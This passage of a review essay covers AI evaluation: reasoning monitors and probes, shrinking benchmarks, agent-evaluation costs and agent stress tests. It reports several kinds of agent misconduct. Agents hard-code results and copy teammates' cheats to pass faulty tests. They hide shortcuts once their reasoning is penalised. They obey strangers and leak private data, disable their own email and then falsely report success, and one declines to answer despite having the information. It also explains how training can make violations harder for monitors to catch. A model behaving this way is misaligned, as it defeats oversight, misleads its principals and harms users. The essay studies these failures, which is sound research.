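*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small run that was not part of any production model. Terms related to cheating appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If both sets of figures describe the same solutions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts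 roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in cheating-related terms.

A university group could test a similar penalty on a small open-weight model. But only Google could discover that this had happened in its own training, because outsiders had neither the model's reasoning throughout the run nor the rules used to score it.

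*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Suppose a model earns 6 points for completing a task within the rules and 10 for breaking them, minus a penalty of 20 if a monitor catches it. Training favours breaking the rules whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. At 10%, for example, breaking them earns 8 points on average. A better monitor can raise the chance of detection, but more training can lower it again by making the model's violations harder to detect. The argument applies to any imperfect monitor whose verdicts affect the reward, including a probe, and is a reason to keep at least one monitor out of training.

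Written reasoning may become less useful even without such penalties. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI researchers studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write in it. Better pre-training and some architectural changes improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the institute's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening,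 some faster than expected.

Activations exist whether or not a model writes down its reasoning, so probes could become more valuable as written reasoning becomes less informative. But the probes in both studies recognise what a conversation or request is about, which is easier than recognising that a model is cheating. McKenzie and colleagues leave detecting scheming to future work. A probe for shortcuts the model doesn't mention would need labelled examples, which Google can look for in its own training runs. University researchers could get examples from a model organism trained to take shortcuts, but a probe that detects those may miss shortcuts that arise naturally.

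## Shrinking benchmarks, and the cost of evaluating agents

A probe adds almost no compute to running a model, but testing a model can mean running it on tens of thousands of tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The main version of HELM, a collection of language benchmarks from Stanford, had about 65,000 questions. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that evaluating one model on HELM could take more than $10,000 in API fees or 4,000 GPU-hours.

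Researchers have looked for ways to estimate a model's benchmark score from far fewer tasks. This works well for ordinary questions but much less well for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

### Estimating a score from 100 questions

The simplest way to shrink a benchmark is to pick n questions at random and report the share that the model answers correctly. If the true share is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 questions and a true share of 70%, that is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the estimate will fall between 61% and 79% about 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

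Much of this error arises because a random sample can be easier or harder than the benchmark as a whole. Item response theory, a statistical method that test designers use for exams such as the SAT, can correct for this. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If a question has b = 1 and a = 2, a model with ability 0 has a 12% chance of answering it correctly, and a model with ability 2 has an 88% chance. If a were only 0.5, the chances would be 38% and 62%, so the answer would be much weaker evidence of which model was better. A question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability.

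Suppose a benchmark has five questions, all with a = 2, and difficulties of −1, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. A researcher runs a new model only on the questions with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and it gets the first two right, for a raw score of 67%. The ability that makes these results most likely is about 0.55. A model of that ability has a slightly better than even chance on the question at 0.5 and about a 5% chance on the one at 2. Adding these chances to the two correct answers gives an expected score of about 2.6 out of 5, or 52%. The raw score was too high because the sample left out the hardest question.

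Researchers estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of models that others have already tested on every question. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used published results for 395 models. It represented each model by several abilities instead of one, since a model can be good at law and bad at algebra, then grouped questions with similar parameters and kept one from each group. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, 100 of the 14,000 questions were enough to estimate a model's score with an average error of about two points.

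Most of that 140-fold reduction was possible because MMLU has far more questions than a rough score requires. For a model with 70% accuracy, a plain random sample of about 330 questions would also have an average error of two points, so item response theory reduces the number of questions about threefold compared with random sampling.

Perlitz and colleagues at IBM focused more on a model's rank than on its exact score. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, tests a model on 20 questions, then on samples of 50, 200 and 1,000, and finally on the full set. It stops as soon as the model ranks too low for its exact position to matter. For seven models not used to design the procedure, the ranks were close to those from the full benchmark, with up to 200 times less computing. The saving is largest for weak models and smaller for the strong models that often interest safety researchers most, because a model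 that may be the best must go through the whole benchmark.

The IBM group also found that removing questions was safer than removing whole data sets. When it simulated other equally reasonable choices of data sets, HELM's top two models swapped places about 22% of the time. Adding a weak model to the comparison could also make them swap, because HELM scored each model by how often it beat the others.

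### When the new model is stronger than the old ones

Maia Polo and colleagues warned that their estimates could become less accurate if capability increased rapidly. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method 50 questions per new model. In one setting, the new models were a random quarter of all the models. In the other, the researchers fitted each method to the weaker half and tested it on the top 30%.

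| Method | Average error, similar models (points) | Average error, stronger models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Item response method from tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Corrected random sample (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression uses data from earlier models to predict a model's full score from its results on the sample. It was one of the best methods when the new models were similar to the earlier ones, but one of the worst when they were stronger. On stronger models, the item response method also lost its advantage and did slightly worse than random sampling.

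Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) did better than random sampling in both settings. It uses earlier models' results to predict how the new model will do on every question. If the new model's predicted score is three points higher on the sample than on the remaining questions, AIPW subtracts about three points from the model's actual average on the sample. Because the estimate starts from the model's real answers, poor predictions distort it less.

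This test was severe because few new models outperform all earlier ones by such a margin. When tinyBenchmarks tested its method on the most recent quarter of its models, the average error was still about two points. But these methods are least reliable when a new frontier model is a large advance on earlier ones, which is when safety researchers most urgently need to evaluate it.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no method beats a random sample with twice as many questions, but their averages don't quite support this. For similar models, the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, while random sampling had an error of 3.3 points with 100. The errors were nearly equal when the best method used 100 questions (2.0 points) and random sampling used 200 (2.1 points). Doubling a random sample is still sensible when questions are cheap to run, because it needs no data on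 earlier models.

For models similar to those already tested, better methods have since replaced the original tinyBenchmarks procedure. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) chose questions whose results predicted the full score well but overlapped little with one another, then used a form of regression that can account for pairs of questions. This beat the item response method unless there were very few earlier models to learn from. The researchers advise against using their method for models much better or worse than the earlier ones. It tends to choose questions of medium difficulty, and such models might pass or fail every question in the sample.

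### Predicting one benchmark from another

A researcher can sometimes estimate a model's benchmark score without running the benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23% of the possible scores existed. Among models with scores on the same benchmarks, two numbers per model accounted for more than 90% of the variation. A model's scores on just five benchmarks, including a science test and a programming contest, were enough to predict its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points.

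They also tested 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release and five known scores per model. The median error was 4.8 points, so accuracy deteriorated less than Zhang's results might suggest. The public scores are inconsistent because developers test their models with different prompts and settings. Running the same benchmark with different software can change a score by more than five points.

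Observational scaling laws apply the same idea to forecasting. An ordinary scaling law is a curve that relates a model's performance to the computation used to train it. To fit one, researchers usually train a series of models of increasing size, which few universities can afford. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used about 100 public models instead of training their own.

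They first reduced each model's scores on standard benchmarks to a few capability measures, S. They then assumed two relationships, which in the simplest case, with a single measure, are:

S = k · log(C) + m

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(uS + v)))

C is the training computation, and k and m differ between model families because some developers get more capability from the same computation. The constants u and v depend on the task researchers want to predict but are the same for every family, so researchers can fit one curve to models from many developers.

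If u = 2 and v = −4, a model with S = 1 succeeds 12% of the time, one with S = 2 succeeds 50% of the time, and one with S = 3 succeeds 88% of the time. Someone who tested only the first and third models might think the ability had appeared suddenly, although it follows a smooth curve. Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities known for appearing suddenly followed such curves. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests.

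A safety group with little compute can use this method to forecast when models might acquire a dangerous ability. The method can't establish what would happen if a developer changed the training data or method, because nobody varied these in a controlled way. A new training method that improved one skill much more than the others could also make the benchmarks unreliable predictors of performance on the task.

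### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

To evaluate a model as an agent, researchers need a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that make it an agent. One complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public attempt to evaluate agents in a standard way. Princeton led the project, known as HAL, with collaborators from other universities and companies.

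The group first built a harness, the software that gives agents their tasks, runs them and scores the results. It can use hundreds of rented virtual machines at once, which shortened an evaluation from weeks to hours. It also records every call to a model and its cost. Adding a new scaffold requires only a small Python function, so the same scaffold can run with models from different companies.

The group tested nine models on nine benchmarks, covering programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. OpenAI donated API credits for its own models, but money still limited the work. The group didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, because it expected this to cost about $20,000, half as much as all the rollouts it did run.

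Higher spending often did little to improve accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold solved 42% of tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another solved 40% for $1,577. General-purpose scaffolds usually cost less than those built for a particular benchmark, but they were also less accurate.

HAL's best-known result is that more reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings for the same model, scaffold and benchmark, and accuracy was equal or lower at the higher setting in 21 of 36 cases. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. But 21 of 36 is close to what chance alone would produce, so the results are better evidence of no consistent gain than of harm. Each comparison used a single run, and some benchmarks had only 50 tasks. The high setting for the Claude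 models also allowed just 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about agents that reason for much longer.

The group learned more by reading transcripts of what the agents did. It searched them with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of the results by hand. In eight cases, an agent found the official answer to a task from AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, in a paper online or on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data sets. On two scientific benchmarks, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Another agent used the wrong credit card to book a flight. A benchmark may give that agent the same zero as one that declines to answer, although using the wrong card would do far more harm to a real customer.

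The group also found a fault in the evaluation through the logs. The official software for TAU-bench, which tests customer service, included a scaffold whose sample conversations came from the benchmark's test tasks, so agents using it had in effect seen some of the answers. The group discovered this only after paying for those runs, and then excluded them from its analysis.

### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

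Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut. Those in HAL typically have between 45 and about 300 tasks, compared with 14,000 questions in MMLU. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, so a good subset of tasks must work for scaffolds that nobody has tested yet.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, proposed keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. A task that nearly every agent passes or fails does little to distinguish between them. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. An eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four tasks in that range, too few for the method to work.

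The shorter benchmarks ranked agents well. For scaffolds not used to choose the tasks, the rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of the same size did equally well on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, but noticeably worse on Online Mind2Web. Scores were much harder to predict than ranks. For new scaffolds, even the best selection method for each benchmark accounted for only about 65% of the variation in scores.

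This is a serious limitation for safety work, which often depends on whether a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how it ranks. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability. The method also removes tasks that almost no agent can do, and a new dangerous ability might first appear on those tasks. Starting a new benchmark requires full runs of at least five to ten agents, so a group can't save money on those first runs.

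Later methods save money by stopping early. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes stopping a rollout partway through and predicting its outcome from the steps so far. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes ending an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough and spending the remaining budget where uncertainty is greater. The second method seems well suited to safety testing because it can leave more money for testing rare but dangerous situations.

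Researchers who want to find failures and don't need an unbiased score can choose the tasks that look hardest. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a language model judged the difficulty of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. GPT-5 failed 91.7% of the tasks selected this way, compared with 64.5% of a random selection of the same size. The selected tasks would underestimate GPT-5's overall success rate, but they provide more failures to study for the same money.

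### What agent evaluations cost

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, set out the costs in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026). The table gives the coalition's figures for testing one agent once on a whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Task | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Serve airline customers | $0.31 to $180 |
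| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need research | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

The coalition estimates that agent benchmarks can be reduced by a factor of 2 to 3.5, compared with 100 to 200 for ordinary ones. The agent figure comes from Ndzomga's results, rounded up slightly. Ndzomga, who also worked on HAL, calculated a total of $46,000 for 242 agent runs by adding up the HAL leaderboard's own records. This total is therefore not separate evidence of HAL's costs, though the coalition's article presents it as an independent reproduction.

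PaperBench is expensive because the agent has to write and run code to reproduce each paper's results. With OpenAI's o1 model, the API fees came to about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Another model then grades the results against 8,316 criteria, which adds $1,320. Each paper also takes 12 hours on a GPU, but at $1.50 per hour that adds only $360 for the whole benchmark. At these prices, a study that tested six models three times each would cost more than $150,000. OpenAI offers a version that checks the code without running it, which costs about $4,200 for all 20 papers but doesn't test whether the code reproduces the results.

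A single run also shows little about how consistently an agent succeeds. Running everything in HAL eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, more than the $250,000 price of a machine with eight H100s in 2024. Ndzomga's task filter might reduce this to around $120,000, but only for a group that needs rankings and not scores. HAL has paused evaluations of new models to focus on reliability.

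Some of these figures are out of date because prices per token have fallen. HAL used prices from September 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. By July 2026, Anthropic's best model cost a third less. When the HAL group wrote its paper, OpenAI's o3 already cost 80% less than it had at release. The PaperBench estimate is based on o1, a model from 2024, and a cheaper model could greatly reduce the $8,000 in agent fees.

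Lower token prices don't necessarily make evaluations cheaper, because newer agents can work for longer. On six of HAL's nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, so researchers who limit tokens to save money may underestimate what an agent can do. *Knowing When to Stop*, from August 2026, reports that single tasks in some agent benchmarks use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At $200 per task, one pass through a 50-task benchmark would cost $10,000.

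The coalition mainly proposes that researchers share their results. Companies, universities and auditors often pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks, then publish only a final score. The coalition's project, Every Eval Ever, provides a common format for detailed results and software that converts records from popular evaluation tools into it. Another group could then reuse a $9,500 PaperBench run as its baseline and spend its own money on a new experiment.

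The Hugging Face article estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined. That seems optimistic for agent benchmarks, where Ndzomga's filter already saves at least as much as reuse would. But sharing results works even for benchmarks like PaperBench that are hard to shorten, and it preserves the full results. Shared results also help researchers develop better shortening methods. Ndzomga could do the study only because HAL and Terminal-Bench had published the outcome of every task, and *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) extends prediction from past results to cases where earlier models answered different questions.

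Even with sharing, someone still has to pay for the first evaluation of a new model. Sharing also carries a risk, evident from the HAL logs, that agents with web search will find published transcripts containing the answers, so researchers need to keep those transcripts out of the agents' reach.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Even a precise score can mislead if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tests whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. It reduces each model's results on standard capability tests to a single number, then calculates how closely that number correlates with scores on various safety benchmarks across dozens of models.

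Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could train a more capable model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and present this as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". Other benchmarks, such as some tests of social bias, correlated only weakly with capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report this correlation for any new safety benchmark. Anyone can calculate it with little compute when enough models have public scores.

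A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that stops repeating dangerous medical myths is safer in that respect, even if the improvement came from more training and not from safety research. The correlation is more useful for deciding where to direct research, since a problem that shrinks as models improve may need less separate work. Correlation across models can't prove that capability caused the higher scores, because the companies with the most compute may also do the most safety training. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that running any benchmark can show where a model fails, even when other scores predict the result.

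*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a wider review led by the University of Oxford, found problems with how researchers design benchmarks. Its 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but didn't define them clearly. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Fixing these two problems takes hardly any compute. For example, researchers can calculate the standard error for a sample of questions from results they already have.

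A review of published papers can show that a benchmark is poorly justified, but not that its scores are wrong. The evidence on agent benchmarks is more direct. Ndzomga cites an analysis of ten widely used agent benchmarks, seven of which either let an agent pass without the relevant skill or gave credit for incorrect work. According to the coalition, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original TAU-bench, because doing nothing was sometimes correct. PlanBench avoids crediting incorrect work by carrying out every plan to check it, but few real-world tasks have such an exact test.

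Ndzomga argues that such faults matter less for rankings than for scores, since giving every agent the same undeserved bonus doesn't change their order. But shortcuts don't always benefit agents equally. An agent that searches for the answers online can overtake a better one that solves the tasks honestly. Agents on AssistantBench were also told not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even after finding the right information, so its score reflected its caution as well as its ability.

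Model rankings can also conflict between benchmarks meant to measure similar skills. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that the rankings agreed better if every model first received the same fine-tuning for the benchmark. This suggests that part of the conflict came from differences in how well earlier training had prepared each model for a particular test. The extra fine-tuning makes an evaluation more expensive, and outsiders can't do it on a closed model unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. The resulting scores also reflect what a model could do after more training, which is more useful for judging how someone might misuse an open-weight model than for predicting how a chatbot will behave as released.

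## Stress-testing agents with repeated runs and controlled trials

An average score gives the share of tasks an agent completes, but someone who wants to rely on the agent also needs to know when it fails. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may always fail on the same tenth of its tasks, which its owner can give to a person instead, or it may fail on any task without warning. A stress test repeats a task or changes the conditions to find out when an agent fails and how much harm the failure does. University groups can run such tests through an API.

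### Eight successes in a row

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, makes repeated runs easy to score because each task has only one correct outcome, even though the conversation can go differently each time. One language model plays a customer while the agent under test uses a set of tools to look up and change orders. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, makes no other change to the shop's database, and includes both possible savings, $54.04 and $41.64, in its messages.

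The group, at the company Sierra, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts, averaged over tasks. If researchers run a task n times and c runs succeed, they estimate it by counting the ways to choose k runs from the successes and dividing by the ways to choose k runs from all n:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs of a task, nine of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contain only successes, so the task scores 0.2.

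GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the 115 retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task eight times in a row, was just under 25%. That figure would have been 2% (0.612⁸) if every task had the same 61.2% chance of success and runs were independent, and 61.2% if the agent had always solved the same 61.2% of tasks and never solved the rest. The real figure is between the two, so the failures were concentrated on particular tasks. For example, an agent that always solves 22 tasks out of 100, never solves 18, and has a 65% chance of solving each of the other 60 has an average of 61% and a pass^8 of 24%.

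A customer with a hard request therefore gains little by trying again. But some tasks are hard only because the benchmark is flawed. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed conversations and traced four of the failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then corrected.

The retail test cost $0.38 per task for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer. At those prices, one pass through 115 tasks would cost about $70, and eight passes about $560. The paper's estimate of "around 200 dollars" for a single pass is inconsistent with these prices, since $200 would pay for nearly three passes.

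The simulated customers are cheap to run repeatedly, but they make mistakes. One accepted a lamp that the agent recommended without checking for the features she wanted. Yao and colleagues say that real customers do this too. Repeating the original experiment exactly requires GPT-4o and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 that played the customers, so it becomes impossible once OpenAI withdraws either model. The tasks, database and scoring program are public, so researchers can still run the test on newer models.

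### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested a wider range of conditions in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They took their four main categories from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures.

| Category | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result each time; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
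| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail; when data formats change; when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate; whether it is higher for successes than for failures; a combined score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how severe the violations are |

Each task's score for consistency of results is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Rabanser and colleagues intended consistent failure to get a perfect score, because they wanted to separate reliability from accuracy, and people can plan around a failure they expect. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeded at random half of the time would score 0.2 on average, so low scores look slightly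 better than they should.

The robustness measures divide accuracy under the changed conditions by ordinary accuracy. An agent whose accuracy drops from 60% to 45% when users phrase their requests differently scores 0.75. For safety, the group multiplies the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracts the result from 1. By this formula, an agent that did the worst possible damage in one task out of 100 would score 0.99. The group leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging would hide such rare disasters.

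The experiment tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from TAU-bench. The group ran every task five times and turned off deliberate randomness in models that allowed it. GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and fragments such as "latest census pls". In other runs, the group changed the format of dates and times, renamed data fields, or made tools fail.

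Reliability improved much less than accuracy over those two years. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Newer models also gave more realistic estimates of their overall success rate. On GAIA, however, they became no better at recognising which answers were wrong, and users need that information to decide which answers to check.

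Most models coped well with broken tools but less well with different wording. The first result may be only weak evidence of the models' robustness. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, but in the group's published pseudocode, the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. The group warns that its faults and format changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

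The airline results cover only 26 tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24 of the original 50. For an agent that solves 60% of the tasks, the margin of error is about plus or minus 19 percentage points, and repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce the part that comes from the choice of tasks. Leaving out the faulty tasks made the agents' confidence look more accurate, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer seems overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

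Running each task five times under ordinary conditions takes 14,325 rollouts across the 15 models, or roughly $26,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price, not counting the runs with changed conditions. OpenAI and Google donated computing credits. The tests use ordinary requests and ordinary faults, so they resemble everyday use better than a single clean run does, but the group used only one scaffold per benchmark and excluded deliberate attacks. Repeating the GAIA runs later could give different results even with the same models, because the agents search the live web.

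Because the method was published, four readers were able to find a mistake in how an earlier version described the consistency calculation, and the group fixed it. The Princeton researchers have also put reliability ahead of adding new models to their leaderboard. Developers may also have responded. The improvements in rule-following and in estimates of success suggest that companies train for these qualities, but Rabanser and colleagues could not confirm this because the companies don't disclose their training methods.

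### Two weeks with six agents

A benchmark can only detect failures that its designers thought to score. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures by letting people interact freely with agents. The group, led from Northeastern University, set up six agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran continuously on its own rented virtual machine, with an email account, files, a command line and access to a Discord chat server. The agents could also edit the files containing their own instructions.

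Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail. The paper describes eleven cases in which they succeeded, one of them from shortly after the two weeks. The failures were of several kinds:

- **Obeying the wrong person.** Agents ran commands and handed over files for people who were not their owners, as long as the request didn't look obviously harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails.
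- **Disclosing private information.** One agent revealed a Social Security number and bank details that the researchers had invented for its owner.
- **Doing disproportionate damage.** To protect a stranger's secret, an agent disabled its own email program, which its owner then had to reinstall.
- **Wasting resources.** Agents turned short requests into background processes that had no end.
- **Reporting success falsely.** The agent that disabled its email reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox.
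- **Spreading problems to others.** One agent passed harmful instructions on to another without being asked, and one sent a false accusation about a named person to its whole mailing list.

The paper also describes five cases in which the agents resisted manipulation. They refused to forge an email, alter stored messages or pass an attack on to other agents. In one case, an agent warned another about a researcher's suspicious requests, and the second agent became more careful. Two agents also correctly rejected an impostor, but they checked by asking for confirmation from the account that might have been stolen, so they may have been right by luck.

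The eleven failures and five successes don't give a reliable failure rate, because the researchers didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them had tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The cases also can't show whether Claude or Kimi is safer, because the two models faced different people and different attacks. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that such failures exist, for which one example is enough.

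The setting was more realistic than most benchmarks because the agents dealt with real people over many days and kept their memories. It was also harsher than careful use, because the attackers were experts and the agents had few restrictions. Some of the failures reflect immature software and could be fixed with better engineering. Scheduled tasks often didn't run, the group had to upgrade OpenClaw partway through the study, and the email agent had no working tool for deleting a single message. Shapira and colleagues consider other failures more fundamental, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and everyone else's text in the same stream of tokens and can't reliably verify who wrote what.

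Nobody could repeat those two weeks exactly, even with the same models. The group has published the full Discord conversations, so others can check its interpretation of events. Researchers can keep a copy of Kimi K2.5's weights and go on using the model after its developer stops offering it, but Claude Opus 4.6 will be available only for as long as Anthropic provides it. The US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on agent identity and security in February 2026. The paper appeared the same month and offers its cases as evidence for that work, but it did not prompt the initiative.

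### A controlled test of how cheating spreads

Harmful instructions passed between agents in the Northeastern study, but the researchers couldn't measure how often this happens or determine what causes it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School did both for one kind of misbehaviour. Vaid ran 17 experiments and preregistered each one, fixing its design, sample size and main measure in advance. Preregistration prevents a researcher from choosing the most striking measure after seeing the data.

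The agents received programming problems from ImpossibleBench, in which one visible test expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it. The instructions forbade any trick to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated, for example by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected wrong answer.

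In most of the experiments, agents could open a file with their teammates' earlier submissions, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Vaid changed one thing at a time, such as the label on a cheat or a warning from an honest teammate. The figures in the table are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model, and come from several experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
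| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The rise from 4% to 94% overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Both figures come from teams whose records contained the members' actual submissions, so agents that saw a teammate cheat were probably more likely to be working on problems that tempt agents to cheat. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Adding that sentence alone raised the number of agents that cheated with an empty record from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

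A later experiment gives a fairer comparison because Vaid decided what was in the record, and the effects are still large. When the record contained no cheat, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, and adding one accepted cheat raised this to 96%. The same change took GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns against using these results to rank companies, citing a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

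Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. The single-sentence result supports this, as do the lower rates after a rejection or an audit. But an accepted cheat also gives the agent working code, which seems to matter too. When Vaid removed the labels but kept the sentence about acceptance, the number of agents that copied the cheat fell only from 81 to 74 out of 84.

Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The evidence that cheating carries over to new work is mixed. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a new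 agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

The evidence is narrower than the total of 20,111 agents from six models suggests. GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for 16,129 of the agents, and five of the six models are from OpenAI. The total also counts agents again in each round of the two multi-round experiments. Counting each agent once gives about 12,400. Most comparisons used at most 17 different programming problems, each with a single faulty test.

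Faulty tests and shared records are common in real software work, but Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Researchers can repeat the OpenAI and Anthropic runs only while the companies still offer those model versions. Vaid found the same effect in two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which ran on one inexpensive data-centre GPU and will stay available. But these models only gave single replies and didn't act as agents with tools. Vaid has promised to release the protocols, data and code with the published article. Until then, outsiders can't check the preregistration, which is in the project's own repository.

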